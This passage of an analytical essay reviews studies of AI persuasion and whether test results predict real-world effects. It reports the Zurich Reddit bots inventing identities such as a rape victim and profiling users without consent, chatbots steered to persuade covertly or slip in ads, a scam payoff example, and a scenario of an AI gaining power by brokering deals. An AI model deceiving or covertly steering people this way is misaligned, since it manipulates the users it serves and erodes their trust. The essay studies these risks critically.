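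*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, had an AI judge pick the best in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. For some replies, it first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Another version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

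The publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that range holds for all 33 accounts in the archive that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, their 1,532 comments earned roughly 200 to 400 deltas, or one for every four to eight comments. The researchers reported that the bots did much better than human users. But they withdrew their draft after a public outcry, and the university said they wouldn't publish the results, so that comparison is hard to check.

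A delta is good evidence that an argument had some effect, because a person awarded it in public without a researcher asking. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect was, since users can award one for changing their mind about a small part of their argument.

The forum is also a very favourable place for persuasion. Its users volunteer their attention, say they are open to changing their minds, and expect to read long arguments (the bots' median comment had 226 words). Of the four advantages on Tadepalli's list, the bots lacked only people's supposed trust in AI. Their deltas suggest that AI doesn't need this trust to persuade people, but provide little evidence of how well it would persuade those who aren't looking for an argument.

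The bots made up for it by inventing reasons to trust them. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the bots' comments claimed a personal or professional identity, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. About 46% referred to the identity of the other person or of some group, and 75% cited outside sources. Human commenters on the forum relied less on outside sources and were less confrontational.

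The archive doesn't show which version of the system wrote which comment, so one can't tell from these numbers which tactics worked. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics may have added little, since Simon notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much" in the *Science* experiment.

The experiment caused outrage because users had not agreed to take part, or to let a machine profile them and lie to them about traumatic experiences. At least some of the bots had instructions to disregard ethical considerations. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only on 17 March 2025, after the experiment was over, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

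The scandal shows why Tadepalli's explanation is hard to test. Researchers who ask for consent get volunteers, whom he considers too easy to persuade. Kalla's experiment partly avoids this problem because its participants used a chatbot for weeks without having to engage with a political argument.

### Political arguments by phone

A study in the journal *PNAS* tested spoken arguments instead of text. The Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) reports that researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue had an AI phone about 4,300 Americans and talk to each for two or three minutes about either defence spending or government help for the poor. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of 14 synthetic voices read them out. The AI asked what the person thought and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. On average, people moved towards the AI's position, and further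 on defence than on help for the poor.

*The Sound of Persuasion* mainly tests whether men's voices are more persuasive than women's. Men and women typically also use different arguments and words, according to the paper, so ordinary conversations can't isolate the effect of the voice. The researchers therefore gave every AI caller the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or female voice. They found no significant difference. The study is better evidence about voices than about the total effect of a call, because everyone spoke to an AI that was trying to persuade them.

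The calls were much shorter than the conversations with debaters and canvassers. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, an AI that talked non-stop for three minutes would say about 450 words. The AI systems that beat the debaters typically wrote about four times as much. The participants also knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although it didn't introduce itself as one during the call.

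When Civox's AI phoned voters for a candidate in 2024, most of them hung up within seconds. Both AI systems could hold a conversation, but the people who spoke to the other one were expecting the call and had agreed to listen.

### Why exposure matters more than persuasiveness

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The evidence supports him on attention, since fewer than one person in a hundred accepted a dollar to start talking. It is less clear that settled views are the bigger obstacle, because nearly half of the opponents in the British experiments changed sides once they were talking.

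He also thinks people overestimate what a 10-point shift means. He compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine.

Hackenburg and colleagues add a statistical argument, citing work by Ben Tappin, a member of the team. Online, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them. A post that persuades 2% of its 1,000 readers persuades 20 people, while one that persuades only 1% of a million readers persuades 10,000. A technology that doubles a message's persuasiveness can't make up for an audience a thousand times smaller.

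虎嗅网 reports that Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since before ChatGPT, told *Science* that AI's persuasiveness is probably closer to its ceiling than to its floor.

The same reasoning helps rank Tadepalli's explanations. The table starts with a conversation that moves people by 10 points and applies the losses researchers have measured. This assumes that people who don't talk to the AI don't change their views. It also assumes that the losses multiply, which may not be exactly true because they come from different studies.

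| What changes | Share of the effect left | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes short, slow replies | about 70% | 7 points |
| People read a warning first | about 52% | 5.2 points |
| Both of these | about 36% | 3.6 points |
| Only 73 people in 8,000 talk to the AI | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
| All three | 0.3% | 0.03 points |

A campaign that could get every voter to talk to its chatbot would move them by 3.6 points on average, even with short replies and a warning. A campaign with long replies and no warning would move the average by less than a tenth of a point if it had to find its audience through ads like those on Facebook. Tadepalli is right that persuasion is easier in experiments, but the main reason is that researchers have already recruited the audience.

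Finding one may become harder. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten the identity checks that keep automated accounts out, and note that a 14-minute conversation is difficult to arrange outside a paid survey. These barriers matter much less to a company whose chatbot people already use every day. Kalla's averages don't show whether his chatbot moved so few people because its hidden arguments were weak or because users rarely gave it a chance to make them, and that is the important question for such a company.

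## Checking the kinds of persuasion the essay leaves out

Tadepalli's essay covers only political messages and social media. It leaves out the settings where AI gets attention most easily, because people start the conversation themselves. They ask a chatbot about the news or what to buy, or talk to an AI companion every evening.

### What ordinary answers do to political views

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes political views. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned each participant to answer without a chat, after a three-minute chat with an AI told to argue for one side, or after a three-minute chat with an AI told only to stay on topic and behave naturally.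 They picked models whose answers to earlier policy questions had leaned furthest left or right on the topic, which gave any natural bias a good chance to show.

The unsteered models had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.2 percentage points, slightly away from the model's own leaning. The steered models moved people 10.6 points further than the unsteered ones did.

Kalla's eight-week experiment left open whether hidden arguments are weak or just rare. Participants in the three-minute chats with steered models couldn't see the instructions either, but they always discussed the policy in question, and the steering worked. This makes it more likely that Kalla's chatbot had so little effect because the policy seldom came up. The comparison is loose, though, since a steered model could argue its side for the whole three minutes, while Kalla's chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations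 about other topics.

"No detectable effect" does not rule out a small one. Converting the paper's odds ratios to points, at the rate its other results imply, gives a 95% range of about −1.7 to +1.4 for the unsteered models. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was about 4 points, by the same conversion. That threshold is sensible for one conversation, but a much smaller effect could matter politically if a company has hundreds of millions of users.

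The size of that difference depends on how often ordinary answers lean to one side. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models, put the same questions to five newer models, and had three other AI models rate the answers. The three ratings often differed, but by majority vote 81% of the original answers were neutral, 13% liberal and 6% conservative. Mistral Large 3's answers leaned the most, with 30% rated liberal and 6% conservative.

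As a rough guess from these shares, the original ChatGPT answers would shift users by about 0.7 points (0.063 × 10.6), if a leaning answer persuades as well as a steered conversation and a neutral answer doesn't persuade at all. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. For Mistral, the same calculation gives 2.5 points, which is above the upper limit the experiment set for the average model, so the guess is probably too high.

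If half of all voters used a chatbot that shifted them by 0.7 points, the average view in the electorate would move by 0.35 points. That is about twice the 0.17 points that a texting campaign might achieve with a very persuasive chatbot and a 1.7% response rate. A shift on a policy matters less to a party than a shift in votes. But all six sets of answers leaned liberal on balance, so the effects of different chatbots wouldn't cancel out. Tadepalli's polling test would miss this kind of influence too, because most of it would build up before the final polls.

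A study in *PNAS Nexus* found that chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions, even though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade (Yale University, *AI's hidden bias*, 2026). Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, calls the shifts subtle and says they occurred even when the information was accurate. For example, a summary of a strike could get every fact right but spend three sentences on the workers' grievances and one on the employer's.

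The two results may differ because most Americans already have a view on gun control, while few have one on a half-forgotten historical event. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment on topics chosen because few people have a view on them, such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900. Participants discussed these topics with chatbots that had hidden instructions, for example to respond as a "radical left" Democrat, and the biased chatbots had a significant influence. However, Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who followed little news or had little interest in politics moved about as much as everyone else, although one might expect them to be easier to move if people are more persuadable on unfamiliar topics.

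A chatbot's effect on people's views also depends on what they would have read otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study that found talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Someone who asks a mildly liberal chatbot about taxes instead of visiting a fiercely partisan website may end up with more moderate views than before. The experiments don't capture this because they compare talking to a chatbot with having no conversation or a neutral one.

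### Answers that users summon into public arguments

On X, users can call Grok, xAI's chatbot, into a public argument and ask it who is right. Everyone who reads the thread sees the answer, including people who would never have asked. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on how people use Grok on social media, including one study of political arguments on X during Portugal's 2025 elections. Studies of use can measure how many people see such answers, but measuring persuasion would take an experiment, such as showing some readers a thread with Grok's reply and others the same thread without it.

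If these answers do persuade people, they may not all help the same party. In the replayed conversations, 13% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were conservative, the highest share of any model, and 20% were liberal. Its answers leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. A reader who believed them all might change several opinions without becoming more likely to vote for either party.

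### Chatbots that recommend products

The largest effects are in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

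| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

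The last column is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people choosing a sponsored book unless the chatbot was instructed to sell. With those instructions, the share was almost 39 percentage points higher than with search. Hiding the sales pitch cut that increase to about 18 points. This again suggests that hidden persuasion can work well if the user has brought up the subject.

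Labels and a warning reduced the chatbot's effect by about 15%, which was not statistically significant, whereas the short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%. One possible reason is that people who learn that a political chatbot is slanted have their own opinion to defend, while a shopper who learns that a novel is sponsored may still think it sounds good.

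The stakes were also small. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Only 30–39% kept the book, so most people valued it at less than a dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. If 35% of shoppers in every group kept their book, about 21 of every 100 using the persuasive chatbot would end up with a sponsored book, compared with about 8 of every 100 using the search engine. That would be a huge gain for a bookshop, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot could triple the sales of a particular car.

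The shoppers did not seem to regret their choices much. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points. If 35% had kept it at first, that drop equals about one in seven of those who had kept it.

This is still an experiment with paid volunteers, so it has some of the weaknesses that Tadepalli sees in the political studies. But the gap between the experiment and ordinary life should be smaller than in those studies, because a shopper who asks for a recommendation is already attentive. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30–45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. The Media Online's *Advertising is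 coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that advertising is moving into ChatGPT and Gemini, which increases the opportunity to steer these consumers.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe research on undisclosed ads in a chatbot's answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the book choices, and they may well understate the effect, since people can't report an influence they didn't notice.

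Actual sales figures would be stronger evidence. A shop can give half its customers a neutral assistant and the other half a pushy one, then count what each group buys and returns. Political campaigns can't observe votes this way. But the companies best placed to run this test may prefer to keep the results private, so AI could be persuading shoppers on a large scale without much public evidence of it.

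Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility of a political party paying for biased answers, as an airline or hotel chain might. Biasing the answers would technically take little more than the instructions that Aldahoul and colleagues gave their steered models. But the AI company would risk its reputation, and a leaked instruction to favour one party would probably drive away more users than one to favour a hotel.

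### Why fraud can succeed with few replies

Hackenburg and colleagues list scams among the risks of persuasive AI. They reason that fraudsters, like propagandists, have always needed people to do the talking, and that AI removes this limit.

A fraudster can also profit from response rates that are too low to be useful to a campaign. Suppose a scammer texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and one in a thousand of those who reply loses $10,000. The 1.7% is the campaign chatbot's response rate, and the other numbers are invented. The scammer would make $170,000 from 17 victims, while a campaign with the same success rate would gain only 17 votes.

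So the argument that AI persuasion must be weak because few people respond to it doesn't apply to fraud, and polls and election results can't test for AI persuasion there. Reported losses are more promising, but they could rise for at least two reasons. AI might convince a larger share of the people it talks to, or it might be no more convincing than a human swindler but talk to many more people. The second would be just as bad for the victims, but it wouldn't be evidence of superhuman persuasion.

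### Companions and influence that builds up

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, defines a companion chatbot as one built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task. A companion remembers earlier conversations, whereas an ordinary assistant answers a question and the session ends. The companion's maker therefore has knowledge of the user and many more chances to persuade them, advantages that the AI systems in the debating experiments lacked.

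The second advantage could matter a great deal or very little. In *AI Companion Piece*, the blogger thezvi quotes research in which 36–42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If we assume that 40% remains, that the effect fades at a steady rate, and that every new conversation adds as much as the first, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − r) times the effect of a single conversation, where r is the share that survives until the next one.

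| How often the companion argues its case | Share surviving until the next time | Total, compared with one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 1.7 times |
| Weekly | 81% | 5.2 times |
| Daily | 97% | 33 times |

If every conversation added the 3.9 points that the pro-Harris chatbot achieved among likely Trump voters, weekly arguments would add up to 20 points and daily ones to almost 130 on a 100-point scale. The last figure is impossible, so the effect can't keep growing at that rate. The tenth conversation surely adds less than the first, because the user has already heard the arguments, and a user who feels nagged will leave. But studies of single conversations can't show where the effect stops growing. Kalla's participants used a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks, but that doesn't settle the question either, because they had nothing like a relationship with it.

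Giving the models personal information about users made little difference to persuasion in the *Science* experiment with 19 models. thezvi expects this to change as developers find better ways to use such information, and worries that by default they will use it to maximise engagement. A year of conversations with an AI companion reveals far more about someone than their age and party, so the earlier results may not predict how persuasive companions can be.

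However, companions could lose an advantage that ordinary chatbots have. Tomaino found that people argue back less with an AI, partly because they doubt that it holds opinions. A companion's name, personality and memory may encourage users to believe that it does. Users who come to see it as a friend with opinions may argue with it as they would with a human friend, although they may also trust it more.

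### Linch's four levels

Linch tried to judge all these kinds of persuasion together. In the October 2026 article for Forethought, Linch distinguishes four levels of ability:

1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation or Henry Kissinger in diplomacy.
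4. Genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than all of these in several important respects.

Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first and second levels. Linch accepts as robust the experiments in which AI beat world champion debaters, but they tested one narrow skill in what Linch calls "quite contrived set-ups", while the guess covers everything from comedy to founding an ideology. With "some notable exceptions", AI persuasion also seems to have much less reach and impact in the world than one would expect from a technology at or above professional level. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

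Much of the disagreement with the experimenters comes from how each side defines persuasion. Linch counts capturing attention as part of persuasion, so an AI that argues brilliantly but can't get people to listen, like the campaign chatbots of 2026, is a mediocre persuader. For Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be an excellent persuader with a small audience.

Linch also gives reasons why experiments may understate what AI can do. Researchers study models that are already months old, and ethical rules stop them from getting the most out of those models. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, the model scored at about the 78th percentile compared with human users. In the draft they later withdrew, the Zurich researchers put their bots at the 98th percentile on the forum itself. OpenAI measured ratings while the Zurich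 researchers measured changed minds, but in this case AI apparently did better outside the laboratory than in it.

Linch considers the Reddit experiment more realistic because it was unethical. Someone who uses AI to seize power or defraud people won't ask for consent or forbid the AI to lie. Linch was more impressed by how readily the bots invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, than by the percentile.

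Some persuasion goes unnoticed, so an impression of the real world can miss it. Only 22% of the people who talked to the persuasive shopping chatbot reported noticing any bias, and only 15% did when it had instructions to hide its intent. If asked whether AI had persuaded them, most of these shoppers would say no, even though it had changed many of their choices. Impressions are therefore a bad way to judge whether AI changes what people buy, though they are a fair way to judge whether it has produced a new mass movement or an electoral landslide.

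### Persuading people by offering them a good deal

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that serves both their interests and yours, then show them the evidence. On this view, the strongest persuasion wouldn't look like manipulation, and an AI that was extremely good at finding such actions would be extremely persuasive without lying. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since a less scrupulous one could also manipulate people.

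One person has only so much to offer another, so the most powerful persuaders arrange deals between other people and benefit from them. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who had little formal power as Democratic leader in the US Senate. Senators got committee seats largely by seniority, and many sat on committees they cared little about, so Johnson treated all 203 seats as things to trade.

If one senator rates her own seat at 3 out of 10 and a colleague's at 7, while he rates his own at 4 and hers at 6, both gain by swapping, and both then owe Johnson a favour. With 203 seats there are about 20,500 possible pairs, not counting swaps among three or more senators. Johnson could find many of the good swaps because he knew what each senator wanted. He persuaded many senators who disliked and distrusted him.

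An AI could keep track of the wishes of far more people and search through far more deals. People would bring it their problems because it had solved other people's, and it would learn more about what they wanted. Simon would class this as persuasion rather than manipulation, but Binder thinks it could still be dangerous. Each person may gain from their own deal and still wish the AI weren't becoming so powerful. A person who refused would lose the whole benefit of their deal and barely slow the AI down.

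None of the experiments tested this ability. A chatbot that argues for a higher pension age has nothing to trade, and the researchers chose what it should argue for. The shopping experiment comes a little closer, because the chatbot could search the sponsored fifth of the catalogue for a book that suited the customer. That might help explain why people kept those books as often as any others.

But Binder's case rests on reasoning and one historical example, and Johnson is an awkward model for a chatbot. He could deliver the seats he promised, and senators knew he could withhold favours later. An AI would first need comparable access to money, jobs or decisions, and people would have to let it act as their broker. Competition might also limit its influence. If several AI systems offer to arrange the same deal, each can take only a smaller cut, and people might use their own AIs to compare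 the offers. Binder doubts this balance would last, because a slightly better system would find better deals and could use the proceeds to extend its lead.

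## What the gap says about other tasks that are hard to grade

Tadepalli ends his argument by extending it beyond politics. He says "the critical question today" is whether AI progress on checkable tasks, such as proofs, will carry over to fuzzy ones, which nobody can grade quickly and reliably. If AI succeeds at persuasion in experiments but not in elections, he reasons, we should also expect less from it in other fuzzy work, such as AI research.

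If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress could become very fast. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also disputes the next step, arguing that even fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence.

Tadepalli's inference combines two questions: whether tests predict real results, and whether training on one task improves performance on another. The evidence on persuasion mostly concerns the first. It doesn't show how much an AI system's training on maths or code helped it argue about a topic like pensions.

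### Why checkable tasks are easier to train on

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For a maths problem, the grader can be a few lines of code. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a typical rule:

R = 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, and −1 otherwise

If the problem is 17 × 24, an answer of 408 scores 1 and an answer of 406 scores −1, however confidently the model explains it.

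Suppose a laboratory has to choose which of ten research ideas to spend a year on. It has no list of correct answers, it waits a year for a result, and it never learns how the other nine would have turned out.

For tasks without a correct answer, developers usually train a reward model, a second AI model that imitates human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r:

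P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. But the reward model only estimates what people like, and an answer can score well by sounding good. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, or "AI slop".

Persuasion is easier to grade than the choice of a research idea, because a researcher can ask people for their views before and after a conversation, but grading it is still expensive. One training run in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used about 61,000 graded answers and took roughly three hours. Holding that many conversations with people, at the 14 minutes typical of the British experiments, would take over 14,000 hours and cost about £170,000 at £12 an hour. An AI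 company could afford that, but it would be training its model to change what paid volunteers say right after a conversation, and the model would get no practice at starting a conversation with someone who would rather not have one.

### Getting a hearing

The gap could reflect a lack of access, in which case the election is weak evidence about AI's skill. Or it could reflect a missing ability if, as Linch thinks, being persuasive includes winning attention and trust. Tadepalli seems to agree when he writes that a canvasser has to get a foot in the door before you slam it.

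Several findings support the access explanation. Hardly anyone in the Yale test accepted a dollar to talk politics with an AI, and few people answered Civox's calls, whether the voice was AI or human. Once people were listening, even the slowed-down AI systems matched coached debaters. Kalla's eight-week field experiment also fits, if his chatbot had so little effect because the policy seldom came up.

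The campaign chatbots are poor evidence that AI is bad at getting people's attention, since humans wrote nearly all the opening texts. Getting a reply is also fairly easy to grade, because a campaign can count replies within hours, whereas it can't observe whether a conversation changed someone's vote. If campaigns let AI write thousands of different openings and trained it on the response rates, it might improve quickly. So even if AI is bad at getting attention, this is an odd example of AI failing at a task because nobody can grade it.

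The best evidence for a missing ability comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. The borrowers hadn't volunteered for a study, and repaying cost them money. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than the human callers. Humans then took over all the cases and made up most of the difference, but a gap of 0.8 points remained after 30 days and barely shrank over the following 11 months.

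Choi and colleagues compared the first calls that borrowers answered and found that people were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a human. But conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise the AI they would pay were also less likely to keep that promise.

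These callers were much older than the systems that beat the debaters, and their biggest upgrade during the study came in 2021. Part of their problem may also have been unrelated to skill. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. They also cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did, but the same callers made about 80% fewer sales when they began by saying they were AI. In Chen and colleagues' political conversations, by contrast, telling people they were talking to an AI made no difference, although those participants had already agreed to talk.

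### An experiment with equal access

A campaign could distinguish between the two readings by giving human and AI canvassers the same access to voters who haven't volunteered for anything. It would randomly assign a human or an AI to write the opening text to each voter on a list. When a voter replies, it would randomly assign a human or an AI again to continue the conversation. Every voter would see the same sender name and the same statement about the possible use of AI, so the label couldn't explain a difference.

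The response rates would show whether the human or the AI is better at getting attention, and a survey a week later would show which is better at persuading the people who reply. The second random choice is important because people who answer a human's opening may differ from those who answer an AI's. Without it, a difference in the survey results could come from who replied instead of how persuasive the human or the AI was.

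If AI got as many replies as humans and changed more minds, the problem in 2026 was access. If humans got many more replies, AI lacks part of the skill. If AI got the replies but changed fewer minds than humans did, its advantage in laboratory studies doesn't extend to people who never signed up for one.

Measuring attention would take far fewer texts than measuring persuasion. With about 5,000 voters for each kind of opening, the campaign would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between response rates of 1.7% and 2.5%. To detect a 5-point difference in persuasion on a 100-point scale, it would need about 400 survey answers for each kind of persuader, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If 1.7% of voters reply and one in ten of those completes the survey, the campaign would have to send about 470,000 texts in total.

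### Software that passes its tests

A program can pass every test and still be useless to people, even though programming is usually the example given of a checkable task. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) measured how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and an automated grader tests it. In real projects, people called maintainers decide which patches to accept.

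METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches this time, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

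Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had missed real faults.

This supports Tadepalli's suspicion of test scores better than the midterms do. The maintainers were paid to read every patch they received, so attention played no part. But METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after a review.

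The two measures improved together, which also matters for Tadepalli's question, although acceptance rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. The estimated difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, so a programmer choosing an AI system in late 2026 shouldn't assume that half of its passing patches are unacceptable, but has good reason to read them before accepting them.

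### Selling to simulated and real customers

Selling is closer to political persuasion, and *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports both test scores and actual purchases. Tannenbaum's company trained a sales agent, Javo, on 4.6 million commercial conversations. In the test, sellers talked to customers played by an AI model and received a score from 0 to 10. Javo scored 7.01, human sellers with at least five years' experience 6.88, the best general-purpose model 6.21, and human sellers with one to three years' experience 6.13.

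Tannenbaum then randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human chat staff instead. Among visitors who started a chat, 21.6% more bought something, made a booking or became a sales lead with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo did about as well as the human staff, with rates of 11.26% and 11.20%.

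The test therefore predicted which AI system would sell more, but Javo's lead over people disappeared. The staff weren't the people who took the test, and only about a third of them had three or more years in the job, so one might have expected Javo to beat them comfortably. If political persuasion works similarly, an AI system that beats champion debaters in a study might do about as well as an ordinary canvasser outside it. That would be less impressive than the experiments suggest, but very useful to a campaign, since a chat with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with a human.

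About 8% of the visitors assigned to Javo wrote to it, even though it introduced itself as an AI. That is several times the response rate of the campaign texts. The difference fits the access reading, because these people had come to the website themselves. But it may also reflect that people shopping for a sofa want help choosing one, since few voters want help changing their minds.

Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that sites earned about 6% less per visitor with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), which looks strange. The GPT-5.2 agent may have put customers off, but Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, so a test by someone with no stake in it would be more convincing.

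### Whether automatic rewards improve open-ended answers

Yin and colleagues directly tested whether training on checkable tasks makes a model better at fuzzy ones, which none of these comparisons shows. They started several training runs from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each with 5,000 prompts. One run used maths problems with an automatic check of the final answer. Another used open-ended chat requests and a reward model with no access to correct answers.

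| Training | Maths problems solved | Win rate in open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths with automatic checks | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The win rate is the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to those of a comparison model, adjusted for length. Training on maths carried over, raising the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on chat raised it about twice as much and improved maths almost as much as training on maths did. More checkable data didn't seem to help, since another model of the same size, trained with 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

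This partly supports Tadepalli's worry. Progress on checkable tasks spreads to fuzzy ones, then seems to level off. But developers don't have to rely on that spread, because they can train on fuzzy tasks with a reward model, as the chat run did. The weakness of that approach is that an AI judge scored the conversations and may favor the same qualities as the reward model, so part of the improvement could be specific to AI graders. Chat answers are also easier to grade than research plans, because a reader can judge one in a minute.

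### How closely AI research resembles persuasion

Research judgement is harder to test than either software or sales. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes testing 12 models from a three-year period on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The models improved steadily, and anyone measuring partial progress could have seen the trend years before the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have seemed uncheckable. A single task can't establish a general rule, but an election is a similarly coarse measure, so AI persuasion could improve for years without changing who wins.

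Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests submitting AI work in settings where people already judge each other's work, for example to see whether an AI system can win a best paper award at a machine learning conference. This would test research ability more directly than any election, although a prize committee judges the finished paper and doesn't see the projects its author wisely abandoned.

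An AI that does research doesn't have to win a stranger's attention, because the company using it wants to read the results. If the persuasion gap comes mainly from a lack of access to people, as most of the evidence suggests, it tells us almost nothing about whether AI can choose good experiments. If AI does lack some ability to win people over, that would matter for the parts of research that depend on persuasion, such as getting a sceptical team to adopt an idea, but not for running experiments.

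The maintainers' reviews are a better reason for caution about AI research, because research results can also pass an automatic check and still disappoint the expert who reads them. Evidence of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic is more direct still. METR and Tadepalli disagree about the size of that speedup, and we would learn more about AI's value to researchers by settling their dispute than from the midterms.
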